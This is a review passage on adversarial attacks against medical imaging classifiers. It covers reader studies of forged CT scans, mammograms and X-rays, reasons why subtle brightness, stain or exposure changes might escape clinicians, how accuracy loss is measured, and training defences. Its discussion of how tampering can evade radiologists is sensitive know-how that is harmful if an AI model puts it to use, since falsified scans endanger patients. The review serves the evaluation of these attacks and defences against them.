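The papers on bias fields, exposure maps and text-guided ultrasound attacks describe their altered images as natural or realistic, but none reports asking clinicians whether they could see the change. There appears to be no reader study, an experiment in which clinicians judge images under controlled conditions, of a smooth brightness, exposure or stain attack. The closest evidence is the blind test of the CT texture attack, in which physicians found its scans more realistic than those of noise attacks. That test does not show how often a physician would have noticed an attack.

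The evidence is therefore indirect. Some concerns human vision and clinical routine, and the rest comes from tests with other kinds of altered images.

### Reasons a style change could pass unnoticed

The eye is poor at seeing gradual changes in brightness. People see light and dark stripes most easily when the pattern repeats roughly two to five times per degree of visual angle, and they need much more contrast when it repeats far less often. An X-ray 30 centimetres wide, viewed from 60 centimetres away, spans about 28 degrees. A bias field that brightens steadily from left to right completes half a cycle across the image, or about 0.02 cycles per degree. Noise that alternates from pixel to pixel across a 224-pixel image completes 112 cycles, or 4 per degree, which is within the range people see best. The same contrast should therefore be much easier to see as speckle than as shading. Similarly,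 people in the macaw experiment by Sen and colleagues tolerated an even colour shift about four times as large as noise.

Radiologists also adjust brightness and contrast themselves. A CT viewer converts each stored value v into a grey level:

grey = 255 · (v − (C − W/2)) / W

where C is the centre of the displayed range and W its width. If C is 40 and W is 400, a value of 40 appears as mid-grey. If an attacker adds 20 to every value, moving C to 60 restores exactly the same picture, and a radiologist who sets the display by eye may do this without suspecting anything. The classifier receives the shifted numbers and can't make that correction unless its developers built it in. A bias field is harder to undo, because no single C suits both a brightened left side and a darkened right side. Adjusting the display can also expose an attack. Narrowing W from 400 to 100 makes every difference four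 times as large on the screen, so a faint difference of 2 grey levels becomes one of 8.

A clinician usually has no unaltered original for comparison. *Jekyll* (Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues, 2021), which describes an attack on X-rays and retinal photographs, assumes that the attacker deletes the original. Earlier images of the same patient may still exist, and Zhou and colleagues point out that these and the clinical notes can reveal that someone has replaced an image entirely. They are probably less useful for detecting a change of exposure, because exposure can differ between visits anyway.

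Ordinary variation in how images are made can also disguise an attack. For chest X-rays, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* lists positioning, the detector and image processing among the sources of this variation. For slides, *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2021) lists compression, rescanning, scanners and staining. The strongest evidence that clinicians accept such variation is the international stain survey, in which experts passed every slide despite visible differences in colour. But Mangaokar and colleagues note that medical images are usually highly standardised in position and exposure. A pathologist who sees slides from one laboratory every day may also notice a colour that would be unremarkable in a survey of 247.

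Finally, a change of brightness or colour can leave a lesion's outline intact, and radiologists look for lesions rather than signs of tampering. People absorbed in one task often overlook something obvious but unrelated, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a 2013 experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe, most radiologists searching lung scans for nodules missed a picture of a gorilla. Mirsky and colleagues suggest this effect as one reason radiologists in their study overlooked traces of tampering.

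These reasons make it plausible that a moderate style change would go unnoticed, but they don't say how large the change could be.

### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

Most reader studies of altered medical images deal with content changes. A radiologist who accepts a false tumour has seen the change and believed it, whereas a style attacker wants the radiologist to notice nothing unusual. The studies still show how well experts can tell altered images from real ones.

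Mirsky and colleagues recruited three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience. In the first trial, the radiologists diagnosed 80 complete lung scans, spending about 10 minutes on each, without knowing that 60 of them contained alterations. The added tumours fooled them almost every time. By the study's detailed counts, removing tumours fooled them for 90% of patients, or 95% of individual tumours, so the widely quoted figure of 94% lies between the two. Afterwards, only one radiologist reported anything odd, some noise at the site of one removal.

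In the second trial, the radiologists knew about the attack and looked for it in 20 other scans. The success rate for added tumours fell from 99% to 70%, but removal still worked 90% of the time. The radiologists recognised added tumours with 61% accuracy and removals with 39% accuracy. They also raised many false alarms and had little confidence in their answers. Removals are probably harder to spot because there is no tumour left to examine.

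One of the radiologists then examined 20 scans in which half the tumours were real and half were cruder forgeries, made by pasting in a tumour from another patient. The radiologist identified all ten forgeries but also called three real tumours fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had misaligned borders and noise that didn't match the surrounding tissue. A texture mismatch can therefore reveal a forgery when altered tissue is next to unaltered tissue. An attack that changes the whole image evenly leaves no such border, but one that retextures a single organ or lesion might.

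### Mammograms at two resolutions

Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018), in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, trained a model to make healthy mammograms look cancerous and cancerous ones look healthy, using the same kind of reversible image translation as the later texture attack on X-rays and skin images. Three radiologists rated how likely each image was to show cancer and judged whether the software had altered it.

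The first test used 60 images of 256 by 256 pixels, half of them altered. The second used 72 images of 512 by 408 pixels. In the table, the AUC for cancer measures agreement with the original diagnosis, so it falls when an altered image misleads the radiologist.

| | Cancer, original images | Cancer, altered images | Spotting alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.48 to 0.66 |
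| Larger images | 0.77 to 0.84 | 0.59 to 0.69 | 0.92 to 0.97 |

On the small images, two radiologists did no better than chance at spotting alterations. On the larger ones, all three spotted them reliably, mainly because the software left a grid-like pattern that was easier to see. Yet the alterations to the larger images also misled the same radiologists more when they rated the images for cancer. They could often tell that an image had been altered, but not what the original had shown.

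By the second test, the radiologists knew the results of the first and roughly which traces to expect, so part of the improvement may come from that knowledge rather than from the change in resolution. Both image sizes were also far below clinical resolution, which Becker and colleagues put at about a hundred times as many pixels.

Early in training, their software changed only the overall brightness and contrast. It later learned to add glandular tissue, thicken the skin and finally insert masses. The first stage resembles a style change, but the researchers did not test radiologists separately on images from that stage.

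### Training radiologists to spot forgeries

Zhou and colleagues ran the most detailed study of detection, with five breast radiologists. It had five sessions:

1. The radiologists looked at 100 real mammograms, knowing that they were real.
2. They judged another 100 as real or not, without knowing that all of them were real.
3. They judged 436 images, half of them altered.
4. They studied 100 examples, each with the real image, its altered version and a map of the difference between them.
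5. They judged 440 new images, half of them altered.

Comparing the third and fifth sessions shows the effect of the training in the fourth. Each arrow in the table runs from before the training to after it.

| Experience | Altered images recognised | Real images recognised | All images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 61% → 58% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 58% → 57% |
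| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 67% → 75% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 82% → 82% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 53% → 46% |

Before the training, the radiologists recognised 29% to 71% of the altered images, and those with more experience did not consistently recognise more. The last column gives little support for Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that education showed promise. Average accuracy was 64% both before and after training, and only one of the five radiologists clearly improved. The radiologist with 13 years of experience caught more forgeries after training only by calling more images fake, including real ones. However, the training was simple and nobody explained what the differences meant, so a better course might achieve more.

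Suspicion alone also led radiologists to doubt real images. In the second session, every image was real, but three of the five radiologists failed to recognise at least 40% of them as real. The best radiologist in the study caught about 71% of the forgeries and doubted about 6% of the real images. If one image in a thousand were altered, even this radiologist would raise more than 80 false alarms for every forgery caught. This problem does not show in the laboratory test because half of its images were altered.

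Zhou and colleagues used images of 1,728 by 1,408 pixels, also reduced from clinical size. Two of the radiologists repeated the test at 1,024 by 832. One recognised many more forgeries at the lower resolution (61%, up from 29%), and the other recognised fewer (31%, down from 51%). So higher resolution does not always help the reader, although it seemed to in the study by Becker and colleagues. A generator has to produce more detail at higher resolution and can make more mistakes, but a better generator may avoid them.

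### Jekyll and the enlarged hearts

Mangaokar and colleagues' software redraws a healthy person's chest X-ray with an enlarged heart while preserving the features that identify the person. They call this "style transfer", treating the disease as the style and the patient's anatomy as the content, although in medicine adding a disease would usually count as changing the content.

Three hospital physicians with experience of chest X-rays looked for enlarged hearts in 150 images, without knowing that 50 were fake. At least two of the three saw an enlarged heart in 80% of the fakes and in 88% of the real X-rays of enlarged hearts. In a second task, the physicians had to separate 50 real images from 50 fakes. Their accuracies were 48%, 48% and 55%, about what guessing would produce, and they agreed with one another barely more often than chance would predict.

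The test favoured the attack in some ways. The physicians worked in internal and general medicine, not radiology, and they saw only images in which a classifier had found the disease with a probability above 0.8. The researchers also sharpened the blurred watermarks on the fakes so that the physicians would judge the anatomy rather than use the blur as a clue. A real attacker would also have to fix the watermarks.

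The four studies suggest that experts who don't expect tampering rarely notice a competent forgery, and that a warning helps unevenly. Their percentages don't carry over to style attacks. A generator that adds a tumour must imitate fine tissue detail, and errors in that detail gave many forgeries away. A smooth brightness change adds no tissue, so it leaves fewer such errors, but it may affect the entire image, and a radiologist could notice that at first glance.

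### Pixel noise under a pathologist's eye

Two studies of microscope slides tested noise instead of content changes. In one, Foote and colleagues took 20 tumour images that their classifier recognised correctly and added noise that made it misclassify them. A pathologist who did not know the labels judged both versions twice, recognising the tumour in 17 and then 18 of the originals, and in 18 of the noisy versions both times.

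The noise evidently did not hide the tumours from this pathologist, but the test had only one reader. It also could not show whether noise might make healthy tissue look cancerous, because every image contained a tumour. The pathologist was asked to find tumours, not traces of tampering, and could have noticed something wrong with an image without changing the diagnosis.

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, tested whether a doctor could see adversarial noise. One doctor, who did not know how strong the noise was, examined three image patches at 50 noise strengths. The doctor noticed noise made against a convolutional network at a strength of 0.19 and noise made against a vision transformer at 0.13. A strength of 0.0015, less than a hundredth of the 0.19 at which the doctor noticed the noise, had already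 cut the convolutional network's AUC for classifying kidney cancers from 0.960 to 0.429.

The exact thresholds are doubtful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a strength of 0.19 allows changes of about 48 grey levels, whereas people in the macaw experiment noticed noise of roughly 2. Stained tissue is detailed enough to hide more noise than a photograph of a bird, but such a large gap suggests that the scales differ or that this doctor was unusually tolerant. Even if the true threshold were much lower, an attack could stay below it.

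A clinician can also catch an attack without seeing the change. Zhou and colleagues argue that when faint noise makes a classifier report cancer in a breast that still looks healthy, a radiologist may notice that the result does not match the image. The same should hold for a style attack that preserves the visible signs of disease. This works only if someone reads the image independently of the software. It fails if the classifier's output determines which images a radiologist sees first, or if an insurer's software approves a claim without anyone reading the image. A radiologist who is unsure about a subtle finding may also defer to the software.

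### Ordinary viewers and recoloured photographs

The largest detection experiment, by Fazlija and colleagues, involved no clinicians and used everyday photographs. It applied their SCOOTER method to six unrestricted attacks, three that changed colours and three that used diffusion models. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the altered image in at least five of six practice pairs. They then rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further images served as attention checks.

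The study reports average ratings rather than the percentage of altered images that people spotted. The table lists the ratings with each attack's success rate against the classifier.

| Attack | Success rate | Altered photographs | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of hue and saturation | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| Recolouring by a network (cAdv) | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
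| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Even AdvPP, the least conspicuous attack, left a gap of 1.1 points between real and altered photographs, above the tolerance of 0.2 that Fazlija and colleagues had set. The simple shift of hue and saturation looked less suspicious than the two more elaborate colour attacks. Natural Color Fool fooled the classifier most often and was also the easiest for people to notice.

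The 0.2 tolerance is part of an equivalence test, which counts an attack as invisible only if the data rule out a gap larger than the tolerance. This is stricter than an ordinary significance test, which can miss a real difference when the study is small. In Jekyll, for example, physicians saw disease in 88% of real images and 80% of fakes. Mangaokar and colleagues found no significant difference, but with 50 images in each group, the true rate for fakes could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 points lower to 6 points higher than the rate for real images.

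We can't infer from SCOOTER's results how often clinicians would notice a stain or exposure attack. The participants knew what a lizard or a fire engine should look like, and were instructed to treat unnatural colours as a sign of modification. Specialists, unlike most people, know what a retina or a lymph node should look like, so they might notice changes that a member of the public would miss. But they also know that stains and cameras vary, so they may accept a colour that looks strange to others.

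Participants also spent about 7 seconds on each photograph and knew they were looking for alterations, while the radiologists in the CT study spent 10 minutes on each scan and were trying to make a diagnosis. The photograph classifier had been trained to resist noise, so the attacks probably had to make larger changes. Subtler changes might fool an ordinary medical classifier. The firmest lesson for medicine is that researchers' claims that their own attacks are imperceptible are unreliable, since people readily noticed all six attacks.

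### What SSIM and BRISQUE can't show

Computed scores are a cheap substitute for human judges, and some papers treat them as proof. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* takes from earlier research the rule that people can't see a change if SSIM exceeds 0.985 and PSNR exceeds 40 decibels. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is a logarithmic measure of the average squared change:

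PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared change)

This rule can fail when a tumour is small. Suppose a scan of 512 by 512 pixels contains a tumour of 20 by 20 pixels that is 50 grey levels brighter than the lung around it, and an attacker erases only the tumour. The mean squared change is 400 · 50² / 262,144, or about 3.8, which gives a PSNR of 42 decibels. SSIM's windows are usually 11 pixels wide, so only about 900 of them touch the tumour. Even if SSIM were zero in all of those, the average over the scan would be 0.997. The altered scan passes both thresholds, although any radiologist who had the original would see at once that the tumour was gone.

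The rule can also count a change as visible when a clinician would see nothing unusual. Brightening the flat grey square by 10% gives a PSNR of only 26 decibels, so the change counts as visible despite its high SSIM, but a radiologist would probably take it for an ordinary difference in exposure. Neither score accounts for what a clinician expects to see, so the exposure attack's SSIM of 0.97 or more does not show whether an eye specialist would notice the attack.

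BRISQUE's designers fitted it to people's ratings of everyday photographs with faults such as blur, noise and compression. Although it seems better suited to the clinic because it needs no original image, it may therefore give better scores to shading that no X-ray machine produces. In the bias field attack, for example, the score improved as the shading became less realistic.

Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 SSIM-type scores with their participants' ratings of individual photographs, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when a score and the participants order the images identically and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For the shift of hue and saturation, SSIM had the lowest correlation, 0.07. The best score, TOPIQ, reached 0.46 on that attack but was close to zero on three others. They also ranked the attacks by combining eight measures that compare whole collections of images or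 rate their quality. Natural Color Fool came first in this ranking, although people found its pictures the most obviously altered.

These correlations come from everyday photographs and could be stronger or weaker for medical images. Some of the scores also have a problem specific to medicine. Mangaokar and colleagues declined to use the Fréchet inception distance for their X-rays because its underlying network was trained on ImageNet, which contains no medical images.

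### What a test of a style attack would need

Recent studies with clinicians show that a reader study has to ask separately whether an attack changes the clinical interpretation of an image and whether it makes the image look odd. The chest X-ray study of text-guided attacks tested whether the interpretation stayed the same, which checks for content changes. A clinician could give the original and altered images the same diagnosis and still find the altered one peculiar.

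In *When Background Matters* (2026), three medical interns supervised by a senior expert reviewed 30 cases for each type of image. One of their scores rated how faithful the attacked image was to the original, which a clinic would not have for comparison. Another combined how invisible the attack was with how harmful the attacked model's text was, so a middling score could mean either that the attack was too visible or that the text was harmless.

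*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) provides a better model, although it concerns content changes. Specialists view 212 images one at a time, in random order and without labels. For each image, they answer the clinical question and say whether it has been edited. The set includes control images edited with the same software but with the lesion left in place, so that traces of the software can be separated from the effect of removing the disease. An editing tool is accepted only if the data rule out that the lesion remains visible in more than 10% of erased images. With 36 erased images per tool, a tool fails if most readers still see a lesion in even one.

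The natural control for a style attack would be a random change in brightness or stain that is as strong as the attack but not designed to fool the classifier. If readers objected to both equally often, the attack would be no more conspicuous than ordinary variation of that size. To show with 95% confidence that an attack changes the diagnosis in no more than 1% of cases, the study would need about 370 images, and readers would have to give each one the same diagnosis before and after the attack.

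Asking whether an image is fake may not be enough, because staff can reject a badly exposed image without suspecting tampering. Studies should also ask clinicians whether they would accept the image for diagnosis, first without mentioning attacks.

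## How the loss of diagnostic accuracy has been measured

Papers on attacks usually report either a success rate or the accuracy that the classifier keeps under attack. If the success rate counts only images that the classifier got right before the attack, one figure converts into the other:

A_attack = A · (1 − s) + (1 − A) · r

A is the ordinary accuracy, s is the attack's success rate, and r is the share of already misclassified images that the attack corrects. An attack that pushes the classifier away from the correct diagnosis should rarely fix a wrong one, so r is usually close to zero.

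Before the bias field attack, ResNet50 correctly classified 553 of 624 chest X-rays, an accuracy of 88.62%. The attack succeeded on 38.69% of those 553 images, or about 214, which reduced accuracy to about 54.3% (0.8862 · 0.6131).

Tian and colleagues probably calculate their success rate only over the images that each network had classified correctly. They don't say so, but nearly all their percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 553, 555 or 548, which are the numbers that the three networks had classified correctly. If the rate had counted every wrong answer on all 624 images, 38.69% would have meant an accuracy of 61.3%.

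Other papers count successful attacks differently. Li and colleagues required the surrogate, but not the target, to have classified the original image correctly. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* counts an attack in its multi-disease task as successful only if the classifier misses every disease that the X-ray shows, so hiding two diseases out of three is a failure.

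### Missed disease and false alarms

Accuracy combines two kinds of error with very different consequences. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the classifier recognises, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. If a share π of the patients have the disease, then

accuracy = π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · specificity

Suppose that 390 of the 624 X-rays show pneumonia and that the network recognises 380 of them. To reach 553 correct answers, it must also correctly identify 173 of the 234 normal X-rays. An attack that overturns 214 answers can then have very different effects, depending on which ones it overturns.

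| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.4% | 73.9% | 88.6% |
| All 214 errors are missed pneumonia | 42.6% | 73.9% | 54.3% |
| 173 errors are false alarms, 41 are missed pneumonia | 86.9% | 0% | 54.3% |

Accuracy is the same under both attacks, but the first makes the classifier miss more than half of the pneumonia cases, and the second makes it label every healthy patient as ill. Accuracy can also barely change under an attack when the disease is rare. If only 1% of patients had pneumonia, the first attack would lower accuracy from 74.2% to 73.6%.

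Tian and colleagues consider missed pneumonia more worrying than a false diagnosis of it, because a missed case can delay treatment, but they report only one success rate covering both errors. The chest X-ray study of text-guided attacks describes both kinds of error in five example images. After an attack with the fast gradient sign method, the classifier labelled all five "no finding", which was wrong for the two diseased patients and right for the three healthy ones. The diffusion attack produced a false finding in all three healthy patients. Five examples cannot establish how often each error occurs, and the study's main measure, AUC, does not separate the two.

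Class balance also affects how to read the best-known results on pixel noise. Ma and colleagues reduced a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy from 94.0% to zero, but its AUC before the attack was only 0.61, so it had little diagnostic ability to lose. Accuracy can be high despite a low AUC when nearly all test images are healthy, because a classifier that always answers "no finding" is then nearly always right. The retinal and skin classifiers had more diagnostic ability before the attack, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.79.

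### How far pixel noise lowers accuracy

In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) trained networks to separate melanoma from other skin lesions and tested them on 342 images, half of them melanomas. They trained one network in the ordinary way. For another, they added copies of the training images that kept the lesion but had the surrounding skin repainted in a different tone. The table shows accuracy under the fast gradient sign method.

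| Noise strength | Ordinary training | Training with repainted skin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.848 | 0.836 |
| 0.001 | 0.213 | 0.325 |
| 0.01 | 0.085 | 0.193 |
| 0.03 | 0.105 | 0.219 |
| 0.05 | 0.377 | 0.415 |
| 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The strengths are in normalised units, so they apply to pixel values that software has rescaled for the network. With the usual scaling for networks pre-trained on ImageNet, 0.01 is about 0.6 of a grey level and 0.001 is about 0.06. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores only whole grey levels, so the weakest noise would be lost to rounding if an attacker had to save the image.

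The best attack with a noise budget of 0.10 must do at least as much damage as the best attack with a budget of 0.01, because the larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does. Stronger noise appears to do less harm above 0.01 because the one-step method overshoots. An accuracy of exactly 0.500 on a balanced test set suggests that the network gives the same answer for every image, and separate figures for sensitivity and specificity would show whether it does.

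Weak attacks and small test sets make other results hard to compare. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that one-step noise with a budget of 0.021, or about 5 grey levels, lowered a three-class DenseNet121's accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. The test set had only 150 images, so the 95% confidence interval for the 62.0% figure runs from 54.2% to 69.8%. Ma and colleagues brought their classifiers' accuracy close to zero with about a tenth of that noise, so the remaining 62% may reflect the weakness of the one-step attack more than the robustness of the network.

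The choice of attack can change how networks rank. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) compares four compact networks. One of them, ABMIL, ranked last on average under the fast gradient sign method and first under projected gradient descent. Both attacks sharply reduced the performance of all four networks.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, to classifiers on five public datasets with a budget of 4/255. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of a classifier's accuracy on each class. Ordinary networks fell to 0%. Networks trained on attacked images scored 73% to 84% without an attack and 57% to 74% under attack. On pneumonia X-rays, the score of these networks fell from 83.7% to 73.9%.

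Newer medical models that answer questions about images have the same weakness. According to *SafeMed-R1* (2025), projected gradient descent reduced their accuracy to about 25%, while a version trained on attacked images kept 84%.

In 2021 results on cancer imaging, noise with a strength of 0.004 lowered classifiers' accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT scans of lung nodules, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms, and from 93.6% to 6.4% on brain MRI. Each classifier chose between two answers, so all three did worse than random guessing. Training on attacked images recovered much of the lost accuracy, but it recovered less as the noise grew stronger.

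### When success rate and image quality disagree

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) examined whether an attack's success rate depends on how much its noise degrades the image. They tested four convolutional networks and three transformers on four public datasets of tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays. They used seven noise attacks, each at budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 out of 255. They made the noise on one network and tested it on every network of the same kind, including the original, which gave 2,240 combinations for convolutional networks and 1,260 for transformers.

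For each combination, they computed the success rate, the remaining accuracy, SSIM, PSNR and the L2 norm of the noise. They then calculated how strongly these measures correlate, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| SSIM and PSNR | 0.87 |
| SSIM and L2 size | −0.96 |
| Success rate and SSIM | −0.11 |
| Success rate and PSNR | −0.04 |
| Success rate and L2 size | 0.03 |

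Image quality fell steadily as the noise grew, but the success rate hardly changed. The ranges below cover all five budgets.

| | Same network | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 93.1% to 94.1% | 75.5% to 79.0% |
| Transformers | 99.5% to 100% | 91.4% to 92.8% |

When noise changes every pixel by the full budget, the image has a PSNR of about 42 decibels at 2/255 and 18 decibels at 32/255. Success rates alone therefore don't show whether the noise is nearly invisible or badly damages the image. Curl and colleagues conclude that papers should report success, image quality and noise size together.

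That advice is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that success is independent of noise strength in working medical classifiers. Curl and colleagues used networks with ImageNet weights and did not fine-tune them on medical images. They also count any wrong answer after the attack as a success, and they don't report how often the networks were wrong without an attack. Random guessing is wrong 89% of the time among nine kinds of tissue and 80% of the time among five retinal grades, so an attack that did nothing could have a high success rate at every budget.

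With properly trained networks, the success rate of white-box attacks might still stay flat, because Ma and colleagues had already reached nearly 100% with less noise than the smallest budget here. That leaves almost no room for the rate to rise with more noise. The flat success rates of transfer attacks are more suspicious, because these attacks usually improve with stronger noise.

The study's comparison of attack methods may also be unfair. When tested on other networks, six methods succeeded 80.5% to 81.4% of the time, while an ensemble attack succeeded 92.3% of the time. The ensemble combined the gradients of all the networks of one kind, apparently including the target. If so, it was not a true transfer attack, and its higher success rate is unsurprising.

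### Noise that is stronger than it needs to be

Style attacks often compare well with noise attacks because the noise used in the comparison is far stronger than necessary. Ma and colleagues defeated medical classifiers by changing pixels by about half a grey level. Tian and colleagues allowed noise of up to 0.1 of the full range, or about 25 levels. Cheng and colleagues' exposure study used 16 to 64 levels, about 32 to 128 times what Ma and colleagues needed.

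Cheng and colleagues sensibly tried several budgets to compare attacks at similar image quality. But most of the noise attacks already succeeded almost every time with full access to the network, so weaker noise might have worked as well and looked much better. The best noise attack in their comparison had an SSIM of 0.95, while plain exposure fusion had at least 0.97. Noise of half a grey level gives an SSIM of about 0.996 even on a flat grey square, where noise lowers the score most. If noise that weak had also fooled the retinal networks, it would have scored better than exposure fusion.

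An attack may use less noise than its limit allows. In the bias field study, images made with the fast gradient sign method had a BRISQUE score of 67.0 on ResNet50 but about 28.5 on the other two networks. The same amount of noise should damage the images about equally, so the attack probably ran at different strengths. Some software stops at the weakest noise that fools the network, which could explain both this difference and why the noise in that study almost never transferred to other networks.

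*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* doesn't state its noise budgets. Its fast gradient sign images had an SSIM of only 0.516, which suggests heavy noise, yet the attack lowered one network's AUC for lung collapse only from 0.756 to 0.733. Such a small drop despite the low SSIM makes this attack a poor baseline, whatever its noise budget.

A fair white-box comparison would find the weakest version of each attack that reaches the same success rate, then ask clinicians which ones they notice. Transfer attacks need a different rule because noise made on another network has to be stronger to succeed. In a transfer comparison, each attack could use the strongest change that clinicians would still accept.

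### Random changes of the same strength

If an optimised change of brightness lowers accuracy, the classifier may simply be sensitive to brightness. A random change of the same strength separates this from the effect of the search:

effect of the search = accuracy under random change − accuracy under attack

If a classifier's accuracy is 89% on ordinary X-rays, 80% with random bias fields and 54% with optimised ones, optimisation accounts for 26 of the 35 percentage points lost. If random fields lowered accuracy to 56% instead, optimisation would account for only two points, and ordinary equipment faults would be nearly as dangerous as an attack.

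Neither Tian and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report such a control. The text-guided X-ray study also lacks one, because it doesn't give the classifiers' AUC on X-rays that the generator rebuilt with an untuned prompt. Wang and colleagues did test random noise in their study of microscope slides.

The measured loss of accuracy also depends on how many changes are tried on each image. If a random change fooled the classifier on 10% of images and repeated attempts were independent, at least one of 20 changes would fool it on 88%. The real figure would be lower because the classifier gets some images right after every change. A control should still give the random method as many attempts as the optimised one.

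Attia and Mukherjee's training experiment shows how a random control can change a conclusion. They trained one network on images whose backgrounds had been replaced with realistic skin tones, and another on images with random backgrounds that did not follow the skin-tone scale. When they moved the test lesions onto new backgrounds, the first network had an accuracy of 0.810 and the second 0.816, a difference well within chance. They therefore concluded that changing the background improved robustness, but that the particular skin tones were not necessary.

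### From public datasets to clinics

In most of these studies, researchers attacked networks they had trained themselves on public images. Such a network can be much less accurate on images from other sources, even without an attack. The accuracy of Attia and Mukherjee's ordinarily trained network fell from 0.848 on its usual test set to 0.640 on 100 images of darker skin from another collection. On the 63 images that most resembled its training data, its accuracy was 0.810.

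Tests on outside data are rare throughout medical AI. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 516 studies of diagnostic software, fewer than 6% of which included external validation.

The harm to patients also depends on what a doctor does with the classifier's answer. If patients receive treatment whenever either the doctor or the software finds the disease, then

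share missed by both = share missed by software · share of those that the doctor also misses

In the pneumonia example, the attack that hides disease raises the share of cases the software misses from 2.6% to 57.4%. If a doctor reads every X-ray and overlooks 10% of the cases the software missed, the two together miss 5.7% of all cases. If the software's answer sways the doctor, who then overlooks 30% of the cases it missed, they miss 17%. If the doctor reads only the X-rays the software flags, they miss at least 57.4%.

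The papers on style attacks discussed here report no measurements of this kind. The text-guided X-ray study recommends keeping doctors involved, but it tested the classifiers alone. A classifier's accuracy under attack therefore can't be used to estimate how many patients would be misdiagnosed.

### Training on noise, contrast or both

Developers can train a classifier on altered images, but protection against noise may not extend to changes in style. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested this with 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from lung ultrasound videos. They compared ordinary training with training on noise, on changes of contrast, and on both. Their own combined method, RTDA, solves

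minimise L(f(x + δ), y) + λ · JSD(f(x), f(g(x)), f(x + δ)) over the network's weights

Here δ is noise from projected gradient descent and g changes the contrast. The first term trains the network to diagnose the noisy image correctly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) in the second term measures how much the network's probabilities differ between the original, recontrasted and noisy images, and it is zero when they are identical. The second term therefore trains the network to give the same answer for all three.

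The researchers measured resistance to noise by accuracy under attack and resistance to contrast changes by the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where p is the predicted probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A prediction of 0.9 scores 0.01 for a sick patient and 0.81 for a healthy one.

On X-rays, networks trained only on noise resisted noise best but remained sensitive to high contrast, and the reverse was true of networks trained only on contrast changes. RTDA resisted both noise and contrast changes, and its accuracy under strong noise was only 3 to 5 percentage points below that of the noise-trained networks.

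The mammogram results were more mixed. RTDA resisted noise best over most of the range, while training on noise alone was mostly no more than 5 points better than ordinary training. Training on contrast changes alone worked best for high-contrast images. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suspect that high resolution makes these networks harder to attack, since even the ordinarily trained network stayed above 50% accuracy under fairly strong noise.

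On ultrasound, noise training again gave the best protection against noise and little against contrast changes. RTDA kept accuracy above 70% under the strongest noise, compared with about 30% for an earlier combined method, but it lost some accuracy on unaltered images. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues don't say whether they kept frames from the same video together when they split the data. If they separated them, nearly identical frames could appear in both training and testing, which would inflate all the ultrasound results.

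These results support training on both kinds of change, but they don't show that RTDA would resist a style attack. The researchers applied preset contrast changes of a kind the network had seen in training and did not search for the most harmful setting. The Brier score also penalises low confidence. A correct prediction with a probability of 0.6 scores 0.16, so a worse score on high-contrast images does not necessarily mean more wrong diagnoses.

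Other experiments suggest that training against one kind of attack gives at best partial protection against the other. On everyday photographs, training against noise gave almost no protection from Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation attack. In the skin study, accuracy under noise of 0.01 was still far below chance after training with repainted backgrounds. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* likewise finds that design choices that seem to help with realistic image faults don't solve the problem of white-box noise.

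In the text-guided X-ray study, retraining with 75% attacked images, which apparently came from the diffusion attack, also raised the AUC under three noise attacks by 0.06 to 0.10. The study doesn't report whether the researchers made new attacks against the retrained classifier. If they reused images made to fool the old one, the improvement may disappear once an attacker adapts.
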